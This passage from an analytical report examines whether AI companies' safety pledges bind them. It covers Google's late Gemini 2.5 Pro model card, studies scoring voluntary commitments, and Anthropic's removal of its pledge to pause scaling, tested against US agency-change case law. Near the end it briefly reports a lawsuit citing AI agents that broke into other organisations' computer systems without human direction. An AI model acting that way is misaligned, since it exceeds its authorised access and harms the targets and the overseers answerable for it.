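Only the claims of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust remained for the jury (Fortune, 2026). A charitable trust claim depends on a donor's gift for a particular purpose, so it would not help someone who had merely read OpenAI's website. In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial therefore ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had made or broken a binding promise.

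### Why vague text is safer

A lawyer who knew these cases would probably advise an AI company to write "we aim to" instead of "we will", leave out dates and numbers, and add a disclaimer. Wilentz told employers to include such a disclaimer, stating "in a very prominent position" that the manual contained no promises and that they remained free to change any working condition without consulting anyone.

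Delta Air Lines included a similar disclaimer in its privacy notice, telling customers that the notice created no legal rights. When customers sued over a data breach, a federal court in California relied on that disclaimer in rejecting their contract claim, according to Manatt's *Court Holds Delta’s Privacy Policy Isn’t a Contract*. After the ruling, the law firm FBT Gibbons advised companies to review their own privacy notices.

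A disclaimer is much less useful against a claim of deception. A company that says it tested a model when it did not has made a false statement, even if it also says the document is not a contract. The safest course under deception law is to make fewer factual statements, which affects descriptive disclosures as well as promises. An investigator has many more claims to check in a system card with 300 specific findings than in one stating that the company takes safety seriously, so the longer card carries more legal risk even though outsiders learn far more from it.

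Wilentz hoped that his decision would not discourage employers from writing useful manuals, and said that it required only that they be fair. He offered no evidence about how they would respond. Vague documents are less useful to companies, which publish them partly to earn the trust of employees, customers and governments. Pacific Bell's managers, for example, would have put little value on a promise to consider their job security occasionally.

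## Google's late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card and the pledges to governments

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card for it until April 16. By then critics were accusing the company of breaking promises to the US and other governments. They said Google owed the public a report and had not delivered one. They did not accuse it of describing the model's safety falsely, since it had barely described it at all.

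A model card's accuracy is separate from a company's obligation to publish it. A company could break a promise to publish even if everything in the card is true, by publishing it too late or leaving out tests it had agreed to report.

### What Google had promised

In July 2023, Google and six other companies accepted commitments negotiated with the Biden administration. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as companies could responsibly disclose them. They should also include the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

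The pledge covered a model only if it was "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4 and other models from 2023 as examples of that frontier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead of those. If "current" meant at the time of each release, the case was slightly less clear, because the model trailed rivals on some coding benchmarks in Google's own figures. But Google was advertising it as ahead "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly have argued that the pledge did not apply.

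The White House called the commitments voluntary and "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". It added that the companies "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations cover substantially the same issues, which leaves the companies free to change their minds.

Google made a similar pledge in May 2024, at a Seoul summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also refers to "voluntary commitments". The 16 original signatories affirmed their commitment to current best practices, including to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses. In paragraph VIII they agreed to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing their models' risks. They also agreed to be transparent about how they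 assessed risks, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. They said their approaches "may evolve in the future" and that they would publish any changes and the reasons for them.

Between these two pledges, Google also agreed to a G7 code of conduct with much the same reporting clause (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

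### An "experimental" release

Google first released the model as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. On April 2 a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that model cards were "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was experimental. She said Google aimed to release such models in a limited way, collect feedback and publish a card at the production launch. But Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier, TIME reported.

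The card appeared 22 days after the release, when Google changed the model's label from "Experimental" to "Preview". Much of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) concerned performance, including a long table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of five rivals. On safety, Google gave results from five automated tests, all relative to the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reported, for example, a 3.6 percent reduction in answers that broke its content rules for text. It said the main safety limitations were that the model refused harmless requests and sounded "preachy".

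Google said its tests included evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. It gave no results for those evaluations and did not mention any outside testers.

Nearly all of the model card was description that someone with access to Google's records could check, but it also contained two promises. Google wrote that it would publish a detailed technical report once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available, and reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

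Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suggested that Google might have launched the model before finishing testing, or might have a new policy of withholding results until full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The card did not show which was true. Google said that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

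On April 28 Google added 17 pages detailing specific evaluations. It had found "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though not yet dangerous ones. It now mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June.

### The legislators' letter

In July 2025 a British legislator asked the government whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that "we expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a copy of the exchange. She did not say whether Google had done so.

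On August 29 the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive signed by 60 parliamentarians, including members of the House of Lords and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and identify who tested each model and when.

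Google answered that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and with outside experts including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute had received the model only after its public release.

Google's answer was a statement of fact, so in principle it could be false and even deceptive. But anyone trying to prove that would first have to establish what the pledges required.

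### Which elements of an obligation were missing

Google had accepted both pledges by name, so they clearly applied to it. Anyone could check whether Google had published a report and whether it covered safety evaluations, but neither pledge set a deadline. Google could therefore argue that a card in April, or even a full report in June, was enough.

That reading is possible but ungenerous. People need safety information when they are deciding whether to use a model, and a company that wanted two extra months could have asked for them in the pledge. If the pledge were a contract, a court would usually require publication within a reasonable time, and it is hard to predict whether 22 days would qualify. A launch-day deadline might lead companies to rush their tests. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its own evaluations to avoid rushing them.

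The "experimental" label was a weaker defence, because the White House commitments covered significant "public releases" with no exception for experiments, and anyone could use this model for free.

The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google had explicitly broken paragraph VIII, because it would not tell reporters whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI accused Google of violating only the spirit of the paragraph on assessing risks before deployment, which leaves companies a lot of discretion by asking them to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

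This is the stronger complaint, because Google could have answered it in a sentence but took until August. But paragraph VIII also has no deadline, and Google might have argued that it could explain its general approach without naming each model's testers.

Nobody had a right to enforce either pledge. When the White House announced its commitments, Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. PauseAI described the Seoul commitments as "not enforced in any jurisdiction". The legislators who signed the letter could campaign for a new law, but the pledge gave them no legal claim against Google. The US administration that obtained the 2023 commitments had left office two months before the launch, and its successor favoured lighter regulation.

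The US government would also have struggled to show that it had a contract with Google, because what the government gave in return is unclear. It had not agreed to hold off regulating, and in the same document as the commitments, the White House wrote that it would "pursue bipartisan legislation".

Neither text named a court, regulator or arbitrator to hear complaints. The Federal Trade Commission could in theory have treated the pledge as deceptive, as it did GeoCities' privacy notice, but it would have struggled to show that a promise made to the White House affected consumers' choices.

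The pledges provided no remedy either, and a useful one is hard to think of. Google would have published the card long before any court could order it to. A court could award damages only to someone who had lost money because of the three-week wait.

The legislators' three demands would have filled in much of the missing detail by defining deployment, fixing dates and requiring Google to name its testers. If Google had accepted all three, outsiders could have judged its conduct much more easily but still could not have taken the company to court.

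### Scoring companies against their pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined the reporting pledge and the other seven White House commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator from public evidence, looking at each company's main model as of December 31, 2024. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the scores, and the full team settled the rest. Ambiguous wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

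The average score was 53 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. Apple signed last and scored 13 percent. The researchers suspected that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the differences in scores may reflect which companies chose to sign early more than any effect of signing.

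Google scored 77 percent overall and 86 percent on public reporting, where it missed only the point for adversarial testing. Despite this good record under a voluntary pledge, it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card less than three months after the cut-off date.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five reported safety evaluations. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro card likewise gave detailed benchmark scores but no results on dangerous capabilities.

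The scores measure disclosure, so a zero may mean only that a company kept its practices private. The researchers were lenient in other respects, giving full marks for watermarking audio and images to companies whose models produced neither. This helped make watermarking the highest-scoring commitment, at 92 percent.

Another group of researchers scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They excluded model cards, reasoning that a framework formally commits a company to continuing practices, while a card may record only what the company did at one point. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

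Anthropic's policy, in the version in force in May 2025, scored highest at 34 percent. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, and the researchers noted that it relied more than Meta did on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

These figures need some caution because the researchers deliberately set a standard well above current practice. Even a company that adopted every best practice found across the twelve frameworks would score only a little over half. The researchers also judged the frameworks as written, so a company with good unpublished procedures could score badly. The ranking matters less here than their conclusion that the frameworks' vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would decide or to determine whether it had kept its word.

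More precise wording would not have been enough. The Seoul signatories had clearly promised to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Yet six of them, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had no published framework when the researchers assessed the other twelve. The Seoul text set no penalty for missing the deadline.

### The case for voluntary pledges

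Supporters of these pledges mostly regard them as a step towards law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, compares them to early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and regulators later built on those practices. A voluntary trial can show legislators whether a rule is workable before they impose it on everyone. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the White House commitments "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation. California has since made it a legal duty to publish a report on a new frontier model.

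Wildeford also argues that pledges can affect negligence cases, because courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a defendant took reasonable care. A practice that several companies promise and follow could become the standard for the rest.

This could also help a careless company, since courts would look at what companies do as well as what they promise. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a research tool, 22 days after releasing it, and xAI had published no safety report on its Grok 4 model by late August 2025, more than a month after launch. If late or missing reports become normal, a defendant can cite that as industry practice.

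Pledges could also delay the laws they are supposed to lead to, because a government under pressure to act can point to a pledge instead of passing a law. After the White House announcement, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was unclear whether the commitments would help or block regulation. In Britain, though, the government reportedly delayed AI legislation in early 2025 to align with the Trump administration, so the Seoul commitments may have had little to do with the delay.

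The Gemini episode is somewhat encouraging for the supporters. Because Google had signed the pledges, reporters and legislators could quote them when asking the company for information. A week before Fortune published its criticism, Google had told the magazine that a model card was coming, so the criticism may not explain why the card appeared. But Google confirmed the UK institute's involvement only in August, when TIME was reporting on the legislators' letter.

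## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its removal

In September 2023, Anthropic pledged in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. This was a much more demanding commitment than the report Google had promised governments. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and published its reasons, which can be compared with what American courts require of an agency that abandons a published policy.

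### The pledge from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic built the original RSP around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level was a set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. When a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If it fell short, Anthropic wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

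The 2023 version had a narrow exception under which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", as GovAI explains in a footnote. The example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, one that AI could help prevent.

In October 2024 Anthropic greatly widened the exception, which no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor. Under version 2, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. If it lowered them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote. In its announcement, which the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes,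 it said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves those safeguards had to stop. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it excluded sophisticated insiders in general and called this a minor revision. The revision may have been minor, but a company that has promised to pause if it cannot meet a security standard can also avoid pausing by lowering the standard. At the front of the same document, Anthropic still described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

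### What Anthropic changed in version 3

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic said this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

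Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. Anthropic removed AI R&D-4, the duty to write an affirmative case and the general pledge to pause. It also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights became one of those recommendations.

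GovAI describes the change as a reversal of Anthropic's default for future safeguards. The old policy started with strong safeguards, which Anthropic might weaken if competitors did not have similar ones. Anthropic now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it promised a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost was similar.

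Anthropic has revised the text four times since. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, more power over outside reviews. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 followed in July and still appears to be in force. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in mid-November the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was its August risk report.

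### Collective action and bad incentives

Anthropic's main argument for removing the pledge was that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that had stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

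In its February announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons why the old policy was becoming unworkable. First, capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, Anthropic might need some safeguards that no single company could provide. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

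Anthropic had considered defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on incentives. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work for years, so the people assessing models were under great pressure to find that no model had crossed one. Karnofsky did not think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. He also argued that a company rarely knows enough to choose the right safeguards years ahead, and that staff work harder towards an ambitious target they can reach than towards one they cannot.

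The collective action argument explains why Anthropic wanted an exception, but not why it removed the pledge, because since 2024 it had already been able to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. A possible reason, according to GovAI, is that relying on this exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot.

Karnofsky's point about incentives is harder to dismiss because it would apply even if Anthropic had no competitors. The announcement about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much could depend on a subjective judgment. But Anthropic could deal with a biased judge by letting somebody else decide, instead of removing the penalty. In version 3 it brought in outside reviewers, but they can only comment, not rule on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

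### Had Anthropic promised to pause?

The pledge was almost certainly not enforceable in court, but critics argue that it was still a promise in the ordinary sense and that Anthropic broke it.

Their best evidence is a reply that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, wrote while the old policy was in force. Someone had complained that the RSP did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear, quoted the 2023 sentence and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He says they also told him the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. thezvi reports both accounts and concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this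 will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another.

Habryka's account depends on his memory of private conversations, but Hubinger's words are on the record. Hubinger has since said that he was only explaining what limits the policy set, and had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. Karnofsky made a similar point about the right to revise the policy, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a stronger commitment. He also said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had made plans based on those promises.

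Hubinger's distinction is consistent with what he wrote, but it would not have reassured the person he was answering, who wanted to know whether Anthropic would stop. Anthropic's description of the old policy also supports the critics. In version 3.4, it writes that the previous RSP had committed it to keeping risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description is hard to reconcile with the 2024 exception, which depended on what other developers did.

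The two sides disagree less about what Anthropic should have done in February. Habryka called the old RSP unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but should be held accountable for having made the promise. thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change early instead of waiting until the pledge became inconvenient.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the analysis for GovAI, began with a rather negative view of version 3 and became more positive as they studied it.

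They were most worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model whose risks were unacceptable. Under the old policy, releasing one without adequate safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and perhaps prompted regulators to act. A pause would also have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. They doubted that a risk report disclosing high risk would have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

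They thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Anthropic would also still be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

In Anthropic's favour, they valued its new reports on models that only its own staff use. No other company covered such models in as structured a way. They also thought honesty mattered. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They preferred that Anthropic drop it openly, partly because they had never expected the company to pause.

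This last argument is awkward because, if a company can justify withdrawing a promise by showing that nobody believed it, the companies with the worst reputations will find their promises easiest to withdraw. Williams and Freund do not go that far, and their final judgment depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how its competitors respond.

### Which parts of version 3 look like commitments

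The tests that courts use for agency guidance, which cover wording, discretion, conduct and disclaimers, separate the parts of version 3 fairly well.

Anthropic commits most firmly to protections it already has. It says it "will maintain or improve" its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It may change the details, but it promises that the safeguards will remain at least as strong. An outsider with access to its systems could check this. Anthropic makes no comparable promise about future safeguards, which mostly appear among the recommendations for "a frontier developer".

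Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is harder to classify, because it words the goals as promises but disclaims them. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening goals just because it cannot reach them. Its record so far is good. By April 2026 it had launched its planned security research projects and finished a report on data retention, and in October it reached its goal on finding jailbreaks ahead of schedule. A court might treat that record as evidence that the goals are binding in practice, though the explicit disclaimer would probably outweigh a few months of success.

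Anthropic has wide discretion over what a Risk Report concludes, though little over when to publish it. The report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. Approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is normally enough, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous. This process partly replaces the old exception, which Anthropic no longer needs before it can go ahead, although it must still describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

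Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Trust can also demand a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish anything except confidential information.

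| Part of version 3 | Wording | Anthropic's discretion | Conduct so far | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ASL-3 protections | "We will maintain or improve" | May change details but not weaken protection | In use since May 2025; the rewrite did not lower them | Commitment |
| Industry-wide recommendations | "A frontier developer should" | Complete | Nothing to test | Recommendation |
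| Delay if Anthropic leads | "We will delay" | Judges its own lead and how much delay it needs | No clear test yet | Weak conditional commitment |
| Roadmap goals | "We will", with dates and a disclaimer | May revise goals but must report failures | Reached several, one of them early | Aim |
| Risk Reports | "We will publish" every three to six months | Little over timing, much over conclusions and redactions | Reports in February and August 2026 | Commitment to publish |
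| Outside review | "We will complete", under two conditions | Decides whether a model has crossed the threshold | METR reviewed part of the August report | Conditional commitment |

Even the entries marked as commitments bind Anthropic only in the sense that a court would read them as meant seriously.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold for automated AI research. It now defines that threshold as either AI that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes in large part from automation. The doubling is close to what the old policy called AI R&D-5. Karnofsky had thought Anthropic could not put the old policy's safeguards for that level in place in time without pausing, potentially for years, or limiting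 its models severely enough to have a similar effect.

Anthropic made the announcement on November 10, 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing. According to Zinner, the company wrote that it had based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR calculated from figures in the unredacted August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, which was close to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by mid-July.

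Under version 3, reaching the threshold does not require a pause. Anthropic instead plans to do ambitious security research, record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically and publish its findings. The old policy might not have required a pause either. Its AI R&D-5 threshold concerned what a model could do, whereas Anthropic relied on a forecast, and Anthropic might also have used the exception for competitors.

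The announcement gives Karnofsky's argument some support. Anthropic declared, on ambiguous evidence, that it had crossed a line, which might have been much harder if the declaration had required it to stop work. But it did so in a document for investors, where omitting important information can lead to lawsuits, so securities law may explain its candour just as well as the new RSP does.

Anthropic slowed down anyway after removing the pledge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that on November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also described a pause in the general release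 of new advanced models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones. OpenAI had delayed training its own most powerful models in September, so Anthropic may have had less to lose by delaying.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the industry needed to slow down. Earlier that year, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week pause probably does not qualify, especially as Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the news.

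The delay shows that a company may slow down without having promised to. It also shows that once Anthropic removed the pledge, outsiders could no longer use its text to argue about whether the company had met the conditions for resuming. Anthropic now sets those conditions as it goes along.

### What the law asks of an agency that changes its mind

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which often means the agency did not explain it properly. The U.S. Supreme Court has applied this standard to several agencies that abandoned a published position.

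For years the Federal Communications Commission did not penalise broadcasters for a single unscripted swear word. It changed its policy in 2004, in a case about the singer Bono swearing at the Golden Globe awards. It then ruled that Fox had broadcast indecent language when Cher and Nicole Richie swore at two other awards shows, though it did not fine the company. An appeals court found that the Commission had not justified the change.

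In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency must show it knows it is changing position, and may not simply disregard a rule that is still on the books. It must have good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to convince a court that they are better than the reasons for the old one. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought an agency should always have to explain why it changed its mind, as well as why the new policy was reasonable.

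Reliance mattered much more in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Since 2012, the department's DACA programme had allowed some immigrants without legal status who had arrived as children to stay and work in the United States for renewable two-year periods. About 700,000 people were enrolled when the department decided to end the programme in 2017, after the Attorney General concluded that it was unlawful.

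The Supreme Court set that decision aside, again by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts found that the department had failed to consider a narrower change: protecting people from deportation while ending the benefits that came with it, such as permission to work. He also found that it had ignored the people who had started degrees, careers and families because of the programme. The government answered that the original memorandum had conferred no rights and had offered only two years at a time. Roberts agreed that this might weaken their reliance on the programme, but said the department had to weigh that reliance when it made the decision. He would not consider a fuller explanation that the department had written nine months later.

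In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the justices considered the preliminary question of whether an agency has changed its position at all. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to let two companies sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes because their scientific evidence was too weak. An appeals court accused the agency of sending manufacturers on a "wild goose chase", since its guidance had suggested they might not need long-term studies.

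The Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that the FDA had never promised to accept any particular kind of weaker evidence, so its refusals were consistent enough with its guidance. But the agency had also told companies that their plans for keeping the products away from young people were important, and then had not considered them. The justices sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider whether this mistake was harmless.

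### Testing the February announcement

If Anthropic had been a federal agency when it published version 3, it probably could not have succeeded by arguing, as the FDA did, that its position had not changed. In support, it could have said that the old RSP had always been open to revision and had contained an exception for competitors since 2024. But the FDA had left itself room in its guidance for the decisions it later made, whereas Anthropic had to remove a commitment from the RSP. Anthropic also wrote that version 3 "represents a change from our previous RSP".

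That admission would help Anthropic under the Fox decision, since it shows that the company knew it was changing course. Anthropic was less direct in its February announcement, where it wrote about restructuring the policy and adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments" but did not use the word "pause". A judge who read the announcement together with the new policy would probably still find that Anthropic had shown enough awareness of the change.

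Anthropic could also easily show good reasons. A court would ask only whether the collective action argument was reasonable, not whether it was better than the argument for the original pledge. Anthropic also explained why its view of the facts had changed, which might satisfy even Breyer. It had expected capability thresholds to be fairly clear, and it described how its biological tests had shown otherwise.

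Anthropic would have more difficulty under the DACA decision. In the announcement, it counted it as a success that other companies had adopted similar frameworks and that governments had drawn on them. It did not discuss whether those companies, its own employees or anyone else had relied on the pledge, or how removing the pledge would affect them. Anthropic could point out that it had always called the RSP a living document, but the department made a similar argument about two-year periods and still had to consider reliance.

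It is less clear how serious the reliance on the pledge was. People who had built their lives around permission to work in the United States had far more to lose than people who had defended Anthropic online or thought more highly of it because of the pledge. An engineer who chose Anthropic over another employer because of the pledge would have a stronger case than those supporters. If there were only a few such engineers, a court might decide that Anthropic did not have to discuss them.

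Anthropic might also have considered too few alternatives. The most obvious alternative was to keep the pledge and use the exception if needed. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement why it rejected this. Karnofsky explained it the same day, arguing that two conflicting plans would confuse staff and that using the exception would probably not alarm anyone. But he was giving his own views, and a court reviewing an agency's decision looks at the reasons the agency itself gave.

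Karnofsky also disagreed slightly with the official account, though the two explanations are compatible. Anthropic presented the political climate as one of the pressures behind the change, whereas he said that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery and that he mainly wanted to fix flaws in the policy's design.

If a court found the explanation inadequate, it could restore the old policy until Anthropic gave a better explanation. Anthropic might argue, as the FDA did, that the mistake was harmless because it would have made the same decision anyway. Even if that argument failed, Anthropic could write a few more paragraphs about reliance and alternatives and adopt version 3 again. The law on changing a position would have required Anthropic to explain itself more fully to the public, but it probably would not have led to a pause.

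### Who could have sued

The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to private companies, so a claimant would have needed another legal basis. SB 53 was an unlikely one because Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with it.

An employee who had joined because of the pledge would have had the best evidence of reliance. But in California, as the Pacific Bell managers' case established, an employer can end an open-ended policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice. The pledge had lasted 29 months, and Anthropic announced its removal on the day the new policy took effect, which may not have been reasonable notice. The employee would still have had to show that the pledge was part of the terms of employment or prove a loss. Proving a loss could have been hard for an employee who owned shares in the company, since they may well have gained from the change.

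Customers had even weaker grounds for complaint, because Anthropic kept the safeguards on the models they were already paying for. Gateway Learning, by contrast, applied its new privacy notice to information it had already collected. Investors who had bought shares privately before February would have had to show how they lost money because the company dropped a promise to stop work.

A regulator could have argued that Anthropic misled consumers between 2023 and 2026 by calling the pledge a commitment while remaining free to withdraw it. The regulator would not have needed to show a contract or a private loss. Hubinger's comments and Karnofsky's admission about the impression people had formed would have been useful evidence. Anthropic would have answered that it had openly reserved the right to change the policy and that few people chose its products because of what it might do with a future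 model.

Four nonprofit campaign groups have since asked a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated November 12, begins with recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems without human direction. Private claimants under that law must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about, which would have been a serious obstacle to a lawsuit over the pledge.

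Any of these claimants would also have faced a problem with timing. According to Anthropic, no model had yet reached a level that required safeguards the company could not provide, so as of February 2026 it had not failed to carry out a required pause.

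## Laws that hold a company to the framework it wrote

No law required Anthropic to keep its pledge to pause, which it removed after California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted similarly designed rules. Unlike Google's pledges to governments, SB 53 has an enforcer and a penalty, but it leaves companies to write most of the commitments themselves.

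### Whom SB 53 covers

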